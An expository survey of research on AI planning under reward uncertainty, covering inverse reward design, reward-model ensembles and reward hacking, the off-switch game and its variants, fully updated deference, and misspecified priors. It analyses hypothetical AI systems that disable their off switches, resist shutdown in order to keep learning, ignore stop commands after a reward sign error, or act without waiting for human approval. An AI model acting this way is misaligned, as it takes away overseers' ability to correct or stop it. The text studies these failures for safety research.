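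Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. The first sets the value of the starting square to zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when its uncertainty is high. The second sets the value of the average terrain counts from training to zero, so the robot tends to repeat what it would have done in training. The third reflects the total reward available in the world, so a path scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis. The training baseline worked best. The researchers attribute this to the training world and the new one being similar, so that the robot could usually find a path like those it knew from training. They expect the best baseline to vary with the situation.

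A planner can instead minimise its largest regret under any hypothesis. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) does this for decision problems that may differ in their rewards. Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis then leaves regret unchanged, because the best return rises by the same amount. In the last row of the table, this planner crosses if it cannot ask, because its largest regret is 6 for crossing and 14 for the detour. If harmful lava were worth −1,000, crossing would have a regret of 996 and the planner would take the detour.

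Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) averages the returns over only the worst share of the hypotheses, such as the worst 10%, so it lies between the overall average and the worst case. With lava at +10 or −10, a robot takes the detour if it averages over less than the worst 71%, and crosses if it includes more. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to an agent's belief about its rewards and measures regret against the action with the best CVaR under the agent's current belief. An agent that always takes the detour and learns nothing about lava can therefore have zero regret.

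### What caution costs

In the example, the lava is good half the time, and the detour then loses 14 points unnecessarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this fault in their robot, which avoids whatever the designer failed to mention, whether that is lava or a giant pot of gold.

A robot may also find no acceptable action, and this becomes more likely as it samples more hypotheses. Suppose its baseline is to stay where it is, and each sampled hypothesis has an independent 5% chance of making a given path worse than staying. The chance that no hypothesis makes the path worse is 60% with ten samples, but only 0.6% with a hundred.

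Worst-case planning can also remove the incentive to ask. In the table, asking has a worst return of −5, because asking loses 1 point and the robot may still have to take the detour. Taking the detour immediately has a worst return of −4, so the worst-case planner would not ask even if good lava were worth a million points. It avoids danger but does not gather information efficiently, which the claim says an optimal planner also does. Minimising the largest regret preserves the incentive in this example, because asking has a regret of only 1 point whatever the lava is worth.

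### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the robot's belief well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose those questions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward includes only the price, so the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and the program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She never notices that she left out overnight flights, and the program later buys one because it is cheap.

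The program can't tell from her favourite training flight how she ranks the others, so it offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight. Each question is a small reward design problem, and the program updates its belief with the formula from inverse reward design.

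Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers in a flight-shopping task and a grid world. After as few as five small questions, the agent made better choices in new environments than it did with ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were picked at random. Carefully selected questions improved its choices further. The agent then planned with its average reward, so it had no special aversion to risk.

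The program picks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the reward function. Some questions, like the one about hiding from aliens, score well on this measure but have almost no value of information. The method also uses only one training environment. If that environment has no lava, every reward function in a question leads to behaviour there that doesn't involve lava, so no answer can change the robot's belief about lava.

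Hadfield-Menell describes a way to collect evidence from several environments. Thirty people tuned rewards for five versions of Lavaland, writing either one reward for all five or a separate reward for each. The robot combined the separate rewards into one belief and planned with the average. Separate rewards took less time to write and led to lower regret in 100 new worlds. Participants rated writing them 5.49 out of 7 for speed and ease of use, against 2.35 for writing a single reward. A 60-person study with a robot arm had similar results. The method still gives the robot no information about terrain that appears in none of the environments.

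*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) lets the robot ask about environments it encounters after deployment. The robot saves these environments in batches, asks the designer to compare reward functions in each one, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In simulations on a 12-by-12 grid, the method with a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. With batches, it identified the reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the number and size of the batches. When each new batch introduced unfamiliar features, it needed about 40.

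Liampas compared planning for the worst of 10 or 100 samples with subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. A multiple of 1 gave the best balance between reward and certainty. The robot showed what Liampas calls "blindness to success". While it was still unsure of the reward, its cautious routes earned much less than the best ones, and some versions stayed close to the start.

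Penalising variance may also lead the robot to prefer a harmful action to a good one because it is certain about the harm, as Liampas notes. Suppose one action is certain to lose 5 points and another will gain either 10 or 20, with equal odds. The second has an average of 15 and a variance of 25, so subtracting the variance gives it a score of −10, while the first scores −5. The robot chooses to lose 5 points, although the other action is better under every hypothesis.

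### Ensembles of learned reward models

Developers of language models often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They can train several, called an ensemble, and use the differences between their scores as a measure of uncertainty. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to use an ensemble: maximise the average score, maximise the lowest score, or penalise answers on which the models disagree. An ensemble takes more computation to train or run than a single model.

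The spread of an ensemble is a poor substitute for the Lavaland robot's belief about its reward. The robot is uncertain about lava because its belief takes into account that the designer never tested the reward on lava. An ensemble is uncertain only where its members disagree. If all the members were trained without lava and happen to score it at +10, the average and the lowest score are both +10, and maximizing either one won't keep the robot out of the lava.

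Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement among an ensemble's models cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose all the models overrate an answer by 3 points. They would give the same scores if they were accurate and the answer really were 3 points better. Only outside evidence or further assumptions can distinguish the two cases.

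Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. If each of J models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55σ², about the same as for 1.8 independent models. However many models of the same kind are added, the ensemble can't do better than two independent ones. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that as the ensemble grows, the trained system's behaviour converges to what is best under the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

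A planner searches for high scores, which makes the remaining errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab study a system that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Under their assumptions about the errors, the expected gap in quality between the best of the K answers and the one the system keeps is at most proportional to √(log K). Increasing K from 10 to 1,000 raises this limit by 73%.

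A designer can instead specify a set of possible rewards directly. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function with a given correlation, r, to the one the designer wrote. They measure the correlation on the situations that a trusted reference policy encounters, and find the policy with the best worst-case return over the set. All the rewards in the set have the same mean and spread under the reference policy, so they share the zero and unit that worst-case planning needs.

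The resulting policy maximises the written reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty's weight is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and about 3.2 when r is 0.3, so the planner stays closer to the reference policy when the written reward is assumed to be less reliable. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimised a single written reward with a similar penalty.

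Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy, provided that the true reward is in the set and the policy enters only situations that the reference policy sometimes enters. Outside those situations, the correlation doesn't restrict the reward, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy never crosses lava, the robot will avoid lava even if no designer mentioned it. But it will also avoid every other kind of ground that the reference policy never crosses, even when it can't reach the target any other way.

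## A robot with an off switch and a person who may press it

A designer who forgot about lava could still save her robot by switching it off before it reaches any. This works only if the robot leaves its switch alone, and a planner with a fixed reward has a reason to disable it, since it earns no more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model of the problem to study whether uncertainty about the reward removes this reason.

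The model is a small assistance game. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person, and only she knows U. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, for U points;
- switch itself off, for 0 points;
- announce the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for U points, or switches it off, for 0.

### The gain from waiting

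A person who decides correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot. Without her, the robot can do no better than act if the average value of U is positive and switch itself off if it is negative. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Waiting beats acting by the average loss she prevents, and beats switching off by the average benefit she allows. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, so Δ can't be either, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign. Her decision gives the robot free information about U, of the kind Good's theorem covers.

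If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. The last column of the table anticipates the next step, in which the person sometimes gets it wrong.

| Mean of U | Spread of U | Best without her | Gain from waiting | Error rate that cancels the gain |
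|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The robot in the last row is almost sure that the action is good, so it expects to gain almost nothing from her judgement. It still waits, but a tiny penalty for waiting would make it act right away.

If the person never errs, waiting for her decision is the best choice whatever U turns out to be, so its expected regret is zero. The risk bound, ρ/C, is then also zero, so an optimal planner runs no risk of a catastrophic action. This result depends on her decision being connected to U. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would never be better than the best of the robot's other choices.

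### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. Each mistake loses |U|, so mistakes reduce the expected value of waiting by e × E|U|. If U has a mean and spread of 1, E|U| is 1.17 points. The 0.08-point gain from waiting disappears when e reaches 7.1%, and above that rate the robot acts without her.

A robot sometimes should not let the person with it switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

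People are less likely to make mistakes when the right answer is obvious and important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a "noisily rational" person, whose chance of error falls as more is at stake. In a similar model, the person judges U with a normally distributed error. With the same mean and spread of 1, the robot then waits for her decision as long as she is wrong in less than about 16% of cases, because most of her mistakes lose little.

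For any person whose chance of allowing the action varies smoothly with U, and a robot with a normal belief, they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the robot's average loss if corrections came at random, and the first is what it gains because they don't. At the 16% limit, both terms are about 0.23. A more uncertain robot (one with a larger σ) will tolerate a less reliable person.

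Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, because a very uncertain robot can't identify a good action to propose. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating its uncertainty lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

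Later versions of the game keep this trade-off between uncertainty and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot's beliefs to follow any probability distribution and treats an irrational person as someone who acts on a randomly drawn utility function. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the person's utilities from what she communicates. It never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

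The person's mistakes have the same effect as the penalty for asking about the papers in the study. Suppose a plan gains 10 points with probability 99.9% and loses 1,000 with probability 0.1%. If she is wrong 5% of the time, waiting has an expected regret of 0.55 points, so the robot should act without waiting only if the chance of the loss is at most 0.055%. The chance is 0.1%, so it waits. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the limit rises to 0.11% and the robot goes ahead. Nearly all of the regret from waiting comes from good plans that she would stop. An overseer who refuses too readily can therefore give the robot a reason to bypass her, even if she would never let a bad plan through.

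### Listening without deferring

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that human error undermines the whole approach. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 points to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 points on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

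This is consistent with Good's theorem, because a robot that defers not only receives information but also gives up the option of ignoring it. Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time and says no. Rob now thinks there is a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Wanted bookings are worth 45 points on average and unwanted ones lose 5 on average, so the booking is still worth 2.8 points on average. Rob is willing to hear Alice's answer, but will book whatever it is.

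Alice's answers could mislead Rob if, for example, he mishears her, she lies strategically, or she deceives herself about what she wants. Neth doubts that designers could solve this by making Rob ignore the possibility, because an assistant that naive about people would do badly at many real tasks.

Neth accepts the objection that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from a badly specified objective, and he sees no reason why a correct prior over human preferences would be easier to specify than a correct reward. In a more alarming version, also based on Russell's work, a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and carries it out without asking.

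The 1.2% figure is so low because a hotel that Alice disliked would lose her only 5 points on average. If it would lose her 100, Rob would keep deferring until her error rate reached about 20%. High stakes make a robot more willing to defer, but only if its hypotheses include them. A robot that had never considered that people might care about the colour of the sky would be no more willing to defer before changing it.

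Neth also questions whether AI agents will value information, since they might not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Besides imprecise beliefs, he mentions decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, under which an agent sometimes prefers not to know. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a machine has reason to doubt that it will update correctly. Any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. These objections concern whether anyone can build an optimal planner that trusts its own updating. The objection about misleading answers is more serious for the claim, because it applies even to a planner that meets all those conditions.

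Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will defer must choose between strong assumptions, which may not describe real systems, and weaker ones, which describe more systems but let one prove little. He adds that it isn't enough for a robot to defer almost always, because a single failure could do irreversible damage.

### When the person and the robot see different things

The person in the original game knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that a robot may do best to bypass a perfectly rational person even when it shares her goals, because it can know things that she does not.

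In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
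| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. Overall they earn 1 point on average.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code then earns 1 point on average. Modern code averages 2.5, because she refuses it on version 1.0, for 0 points, and allows it on version 2.0, for 5. The overall average is 1.75, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best possible. The whole improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused because she couldn't tell it from modern code that would crash her computer.

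Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait. If she sees the whole version number, the best plan is for it to wait with one type of code and run the other without waiting. Their average score rises from 1 to 1.33, but she now gets to decide in only half of the cases.

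A better remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it knows. If it could say which type of code it had written, it could always wait, and she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal, though other policies may be equally good. The assistant has to be able to send enough information, because they also find cases in which letting it send slightly more makes it defer less.

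Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to worry about these plans even though they all maximise the person's own payoff, because the payoff in the model may capture only part of what she wants. If she also values having the final say over what runs on her computer, the extra 0.75 points may not be worth it to her.

### A robot that has learned all it can

So far, the robot could learn about U only from the person's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation of their model. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn U in some other way and then decide for itself. If the robot's belief about U has a mean and spread of 1, waiting for a person who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 1.02 points. Disabling the switch and then learning U exactly is worth 1.08, because once the robot knows U, deferring to a person who might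 be wrong can only lower its score.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts to make blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, and the AI concludes that the blue paperclip theory is wrong.

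If it now guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. It would do better to let people switch it off if they would then achieve more than half of its true goal without it. But it could do even better by resisting, finding out which of the two theories is right, and acting on that one. If people actually want neither paperclips nor staples, its uncertainty has only delayed the disaster. An AI that foresees the benefit of learning more will resist from the start, because it can't finish learning once it is off.

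The objection is weaker if one of the AI's theories is correct. By the time it has learned everything, it is pursuing what people want, and switching it off would be a mistake. The danger arises when none of its theories is correct, because more evidence then makes the AI more confident in whichever wrong theory fits best, and so less willing to defer.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated how much this matters. Russell thought the argument understated the advance of having machines learn human values instead of asking people to write them down. He compared this advance to writing a provably correct algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads to the wrong goal, having learned that goal from people gives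 the AI no reason to accept being shut down.

A related problem appears when the game has more than one round, because a robot that is off can't help with later tasks. Suppose it has a second idea that is equally likely to gain or lose 1 point a day for the next 98 days. Staying on to ask about it is worth 49 points on average. If the person presses the switch only because she dislikes the first idea, the robot has good reason to ignore her. A third answer, "not that, but stay on", avoids this conflict. The robot can then infer from a press that it has nothing useful to offer.

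### An error in the reward model

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a single programming mistake can remove this property from a robot that is uncertain about its reward. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

His robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 point and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 points or −50. Only the person knows θ. She recommends a path, and a robot that works properly infers θ from her recommendation and takes that path.

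However, there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, and the robot therefore believes the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54 points, and both are better than the safe path. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still learns from what the person says, but nothing it could learn would change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50 points, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2 points, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9. The average is therefore negative whatever she recommends.

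Carey next puts a shutdown button partway along the risky path. This changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing and ignores the instruction to stop. He then programs the robot to obey that instruction regardless of its calculations. The person can now recommend the safe path every time and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She gets 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9.

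The repair fails if the robot can reach the end of the risky path without passing the button, because a faulty robot will take that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, since working robots then shut down too and accomplish nothing. Carey also tries giving it a reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but not if it slightly raises it, perhaps because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

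A programmer's mistake can make any design fail, but Carey objects to how much the programmers must get right in this one. A shutdown button is a last resort for when everything else has failed, yet in the off-switch game it works only if the prior, the reward function and the robot's way of classifying actions contain no critical errors. He would prefer a small, separate module that engineers could verify and that would override the rest of the system. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module, and Carey thinks researchers could describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

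*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. He proves that, in a one-round version of Garber's game, the agent always waits, whatever each side knows. In the file example without messages, always waiting would reduce the average score from 1.75 points to 1. The guarantee no longer depends on the agent's uncertainty about human preferences, but it requires the agent to represent the safety objectives accurately. If the agent has learned them with small errors, violations are possible, but Nayebi's result limits their probability.

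### When to obey, and how to notice a wrong model

A robot could avoid many of these problems by following every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) calculate the loss from doing so. In their setup, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot learns about her preferences from them and decides each time whether to obey. They prove that a robot that has a correct model and chooses the best action under its belief never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if her orders are always optimal.

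Disobedience can bring a greater benefit when the person makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to achieve it because her orders are less informative. In the long run, the robot follows only the orders that are best for her.

This result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, and its model assumes that every extra kilometre per hour adds the same value for its owner, positive or negative. Then 50 can never be the single best speed in the model. If she orders it because she wants a balance between speed and safety, the car will treat her order as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with a correct model, but still did better than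 blindly obedient ones. A designer who is unsure what matters should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also give a reason to prefer a robot that isn't an optimal planner. This robot uses maximum likelihood, which means it ignores its prior and acts on the preferences that make the person's past orders most likely. If she is noisily rational and makes mistakes more or less often than the robot assumes, its estimate of how strongly she feels will be off by a constant factor, but its choices will not change. An optimal planner weighs her orders against its prior, so the same wrong assumption can change what it does.

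Maximum likelihood also lets a robot detect missing features. A robot with the right model should nearly always obey a first order, because some set of preferences will usually make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders, then check whether its model would have led it to obey each one if that order had been the first. If the model often fails this test, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others. The car's model would fail the test after ten orders to drive at 50, so the car would keep obeying its owner.

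Carey replies that the test can't catch errors in how the robot perceives the orders. For example, a robot might mistake a good action and a bad one for the same action. If the person always orders the good action, the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, then performs the bad action forever. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every instruction to stop.

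### A wrong account of how people choose

The remaining weak point is the model that connects a person's choices to her preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* lists the three most common models in research on inferring rewards from behaviour. One assumes that people choose optimally, and the other two, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, add randomness in different ways. Real behaviour is much more complicated than any of these models.

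A wrong model of how a person chooses can do more harm than a lack of evidence, because it can make the robot confident when it shouldn't be. Suppose a robot asks a busy manager to approve a certain kind of plan. It thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad for her, and assumes that she approves good plans 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. In fact, she has stopped reading the requests and approves 90% of them whether the plans are good or bad. Her answers contain no information about the plan, so the robot's belief should stay at 50%.

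Instead, two approvals raise the robot's confidence that the plan is good to 98.8%. If a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot now has no reason to wait for her. Making it keep asking only increases the error. After ten requests, with nine approvals and one refusal, the robot puts the odds that the plan is good at 43 million to one. If she later notices the damage and starts to refuse, the robot will treat each refusal as a probable slip. She would have to refuse eight times in a row to bring it back to even odds.

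The test for missing features would not help here, because the robot expects a person who likes the plan to approve it 90% of the time, and she approves it at that rate. It would help to include the hypothesis that she isn't reading. If the robot starts with a 5% probability that this is true, the same ten answers leave a 4.8% chance that the plan is bad, and further approvals at the same rate will not reduce it. The robot then has a reason to look for a different kind of evidence, for example by including a request that no attentive person would approve.

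Some wrong accounts of a person's behaviour are harder to correct because they fit further observations of it as well as the truth does. Suppose a woman orders a takeaway nine evenings out of ten. She may prefer takeaways and occasionally choose at random, or she may prefer to cook but usually give in when she is tired. Both explanations predict the same orders, but they call for opposite kinds of help. A robot that considers only the first will become more certain with each order that she doesn't want to cook. Milli and colleagues point to work by Evans and colleagues (2016) that models people who are inconsistent over time or hold false beliefs. Such models let the robot consider the second explanation, but it still needs other evidence to choose between the two, such as what she puts on her shopping list when she isn't tired.

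## A slot machine with a hidden trap and a mistaken prior

A planner can be wrong about the world as well as about the people in it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a slot machine with two arms to measure the damage from such errors. One arm pays 1 point on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm pays more often. In a risky world, that arm is also a trap, because a small share of its pulls lose 1,000 points. The agent must keep choosing between the two arms because it has no option to do nothing.

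The danger here is a fact about the machine, but a planner can treat it as a hidden θ, just as it would treat an unknown reward function.

The experimenters gave some agents a probability that the world was risky. Another agent had none and judged each arm by the type of world that was worse for that arm. All the agents in the table were greedy, meaning that on each pull they took the arm to which they gave the best immediate score. Regret is measured against a player who knows the true world.

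| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |

The experiment's results imply its run length and the trap's average loss. In mostly safe worlds, regret reaches 40 points. Each pull of the poorer arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points on average, so a run lasts 100 pulls. In mostly risky worlds, regret reaches 960 points, or 9.6 per pull. Without the trap, the trapped arm would be 0.4 points per pull better than the other, so the trap's average loss must be 10 points per pull, which is a 1% chance of losing 1,000.

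An agent that expects a risky world tries to pull the poorer arm, so it moves away from whichever arm has been giving rewards. On average it pulls the trapped arm about three times before it learns which one to avoid. Its chance of springing the trap is therefore about 3%, close to the 4% in the table. The agent with the mistaken prior settles on the richer arm and stays there until it loses 1,000 points, which has a 63% chance of happening within 100 pulls. That loss is impossible in a safe world, so it corrects the agent's belief at once. Regret is highest in the runs where the agent never springs the trap, because regret in this experiment counts the average loss from each pull, and the agent keeps pulling the trapped arm.

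Aryal and colleagues also tried posterior (Thompson) sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and acts as if it were true. A catastrophe occurred in 7.5% of runs with the correct prior and 64.5% with the mistaken one.

### Exact planning with the wrong prior

None of these agents is an optimal planner in the sense of the belief equation. A greedy agent looks only one pull ahead, and posterior sampling chooses an arm without accounting for what the pull will reveal. A planner that did account for this might have escaped the trap.

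Suppose the agent already knows which arm pays more and gives a risky world a probability of 1%. The richer arm pays 0.4 points more per pull, and the trap has an expected loss of 1% of 10 points, or 0.1. The richer arm is therefore 0.3 points better on the next pull, and looking further ahead only strengthens the case for it. The poorer arm behaves identically in both worlds, so the agent can learn about the trap only by pulling the richer arm and risking the loss.

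A planner can pull the richer arm until a catastrophe occurs and then switch. Over the whole run, this plan gains 40 points over the poorer arm in a safe world. In a risky world it loses 609 on average, because the agent pulls the trapped arm about 63 times. With a 1% belief in risk, the plan is worth 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 609, or about 33.5 points. An exact planner follows it whenever its belief in risk is below about 6.2%. This makes it slightly bolder than the greedy agent, whose limit is 4% because it ignores that it would learn from a catastrophe and stop.

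The risk bound shows the same thing through its b(θ) term. Treat the run as one choice between the two arms, with a loss C of 609 points for choosing the richer arm in a risky world. The cautious alternative, the poorer arm, has an expected regret of 40(1 − b), where b is the prior probability of a risky world. The chance that an optimal planner chooses the richer arm when the world really is risky is then at most

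40(1 − b) / (609b)

This limit is 0.07% when b is 99%. When b is 1%, the limit is 650%, so it has no effect. It falls below 100% as b rises past 6.2%, which is exactly where the planner's decision changes.

The outcome would change if the mistaken agent could give up 1 point to learn reliably whether its world was risky. Before the first pull, the answer would be worth 1% of 609, or about 6 points. An exact planner would ask as long as it put the chance of risk above about 0.16%. A greedy agent would give up only 0.1 points for the answer, because it considers a single pull. The machine in the experiment offers no such source of information.

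### Whether experience corrects the prior

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) points out that a wrong prior typically matters less as evidence accumulates for a passive learner, which receives the same data whatever it believes. An agent that chooses its own actions can choose ones that never produce evidence against its prior.

The known limits on the damage are not very reassuring. For a special but representative case, Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove that the worst-case regret of posterior sampling over T pulls grows in proportion to √(T/p) when the prior is poor, where p is the prior probability of the truth. Dividing p by 100 makes this limit 10 times larger and the risk permitted by the risk bound 100 times larger.

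Simchowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare an agent that has the wrong prior with one that has the right prior. Over H pulls, the difference in their total reward is at most

2H² × (distance between the priors) × (range of average rewards)

The distance between the two priors is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any one event. No agent can lose more than H times the range, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2H). For 100 pulls, that threshold is half a percentage point. The priors in the trap experiment differ by 98 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative there.

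A prior can also be too cautious. An agent that is 99% sure its world is risky, but faces a safe machine, pulls the poorer arm, learns nothing about the trap, and loses 0.4 points per pull. A greedy agent would do this forever, but an exact planner would eventually test the richer arm if it had enough pulls left to benefit. In a risky world, testing that arm until the trap springs loses at most about 960 points on average, while the gain in a safe world grows with the number of pulls remaining. At 99% belief in risk, the test is worthwhile if at least about 240,000 pulls remain.

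This works only because the possible loss from testing is limited. If the feared loss grew as fast as the possible gain, a longer future would not help.

### A prior that rules out exploring

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed priors with that property in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They study AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected discounted reward. AIXI uses a universal prior, which gives every such environment a probability above zero and typically favours those that a short program can describe. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine. If the task is only to predict a sequence, choosing a different machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee exists for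 an agent that acts.

Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any computable policy, for example "always pull the left arm". They then add a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome hell, and they call a prior dogmatic if it gives the hypothesis a high probability.

In the machine with no trap, the left arm pays 0.3 per pull and the right arm 0.7. Suppose the agent's prior assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that pulling the right arm even once leads to hell. Even if every other hypothesis predicted the maximum reward of 1 per pull forever after, pulling the right arm would be worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per pull. The left arm is worth 0.3, so the agent stays with it. Pulling the left arm never changes the 80%, because the hell hypothesis makes the same predictions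 about that arm as the rest of the prior does. Only pulling the right arm could refute the hypothesis, so the agent never learns that it is false.

The general theorem holds for any positive threshold ε, however small. The dogmatic agent follows the chosen policy as long as it expects more than ε reward from it. Since the policy can be any computable one, a Bayes-optimal agent can behave in almost any way, including doing nothing and never exploring, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses.

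Such an agent is consistent with the claim that optimal planners avoid actions that would be catastrophic under a plausible hypothesis. But its prior makes a harmless action look catastrophic. With a different prior, the optimal plan could include exploring, but with this one it is to gather no information about the action, so the agent never learns that the action is harmless.

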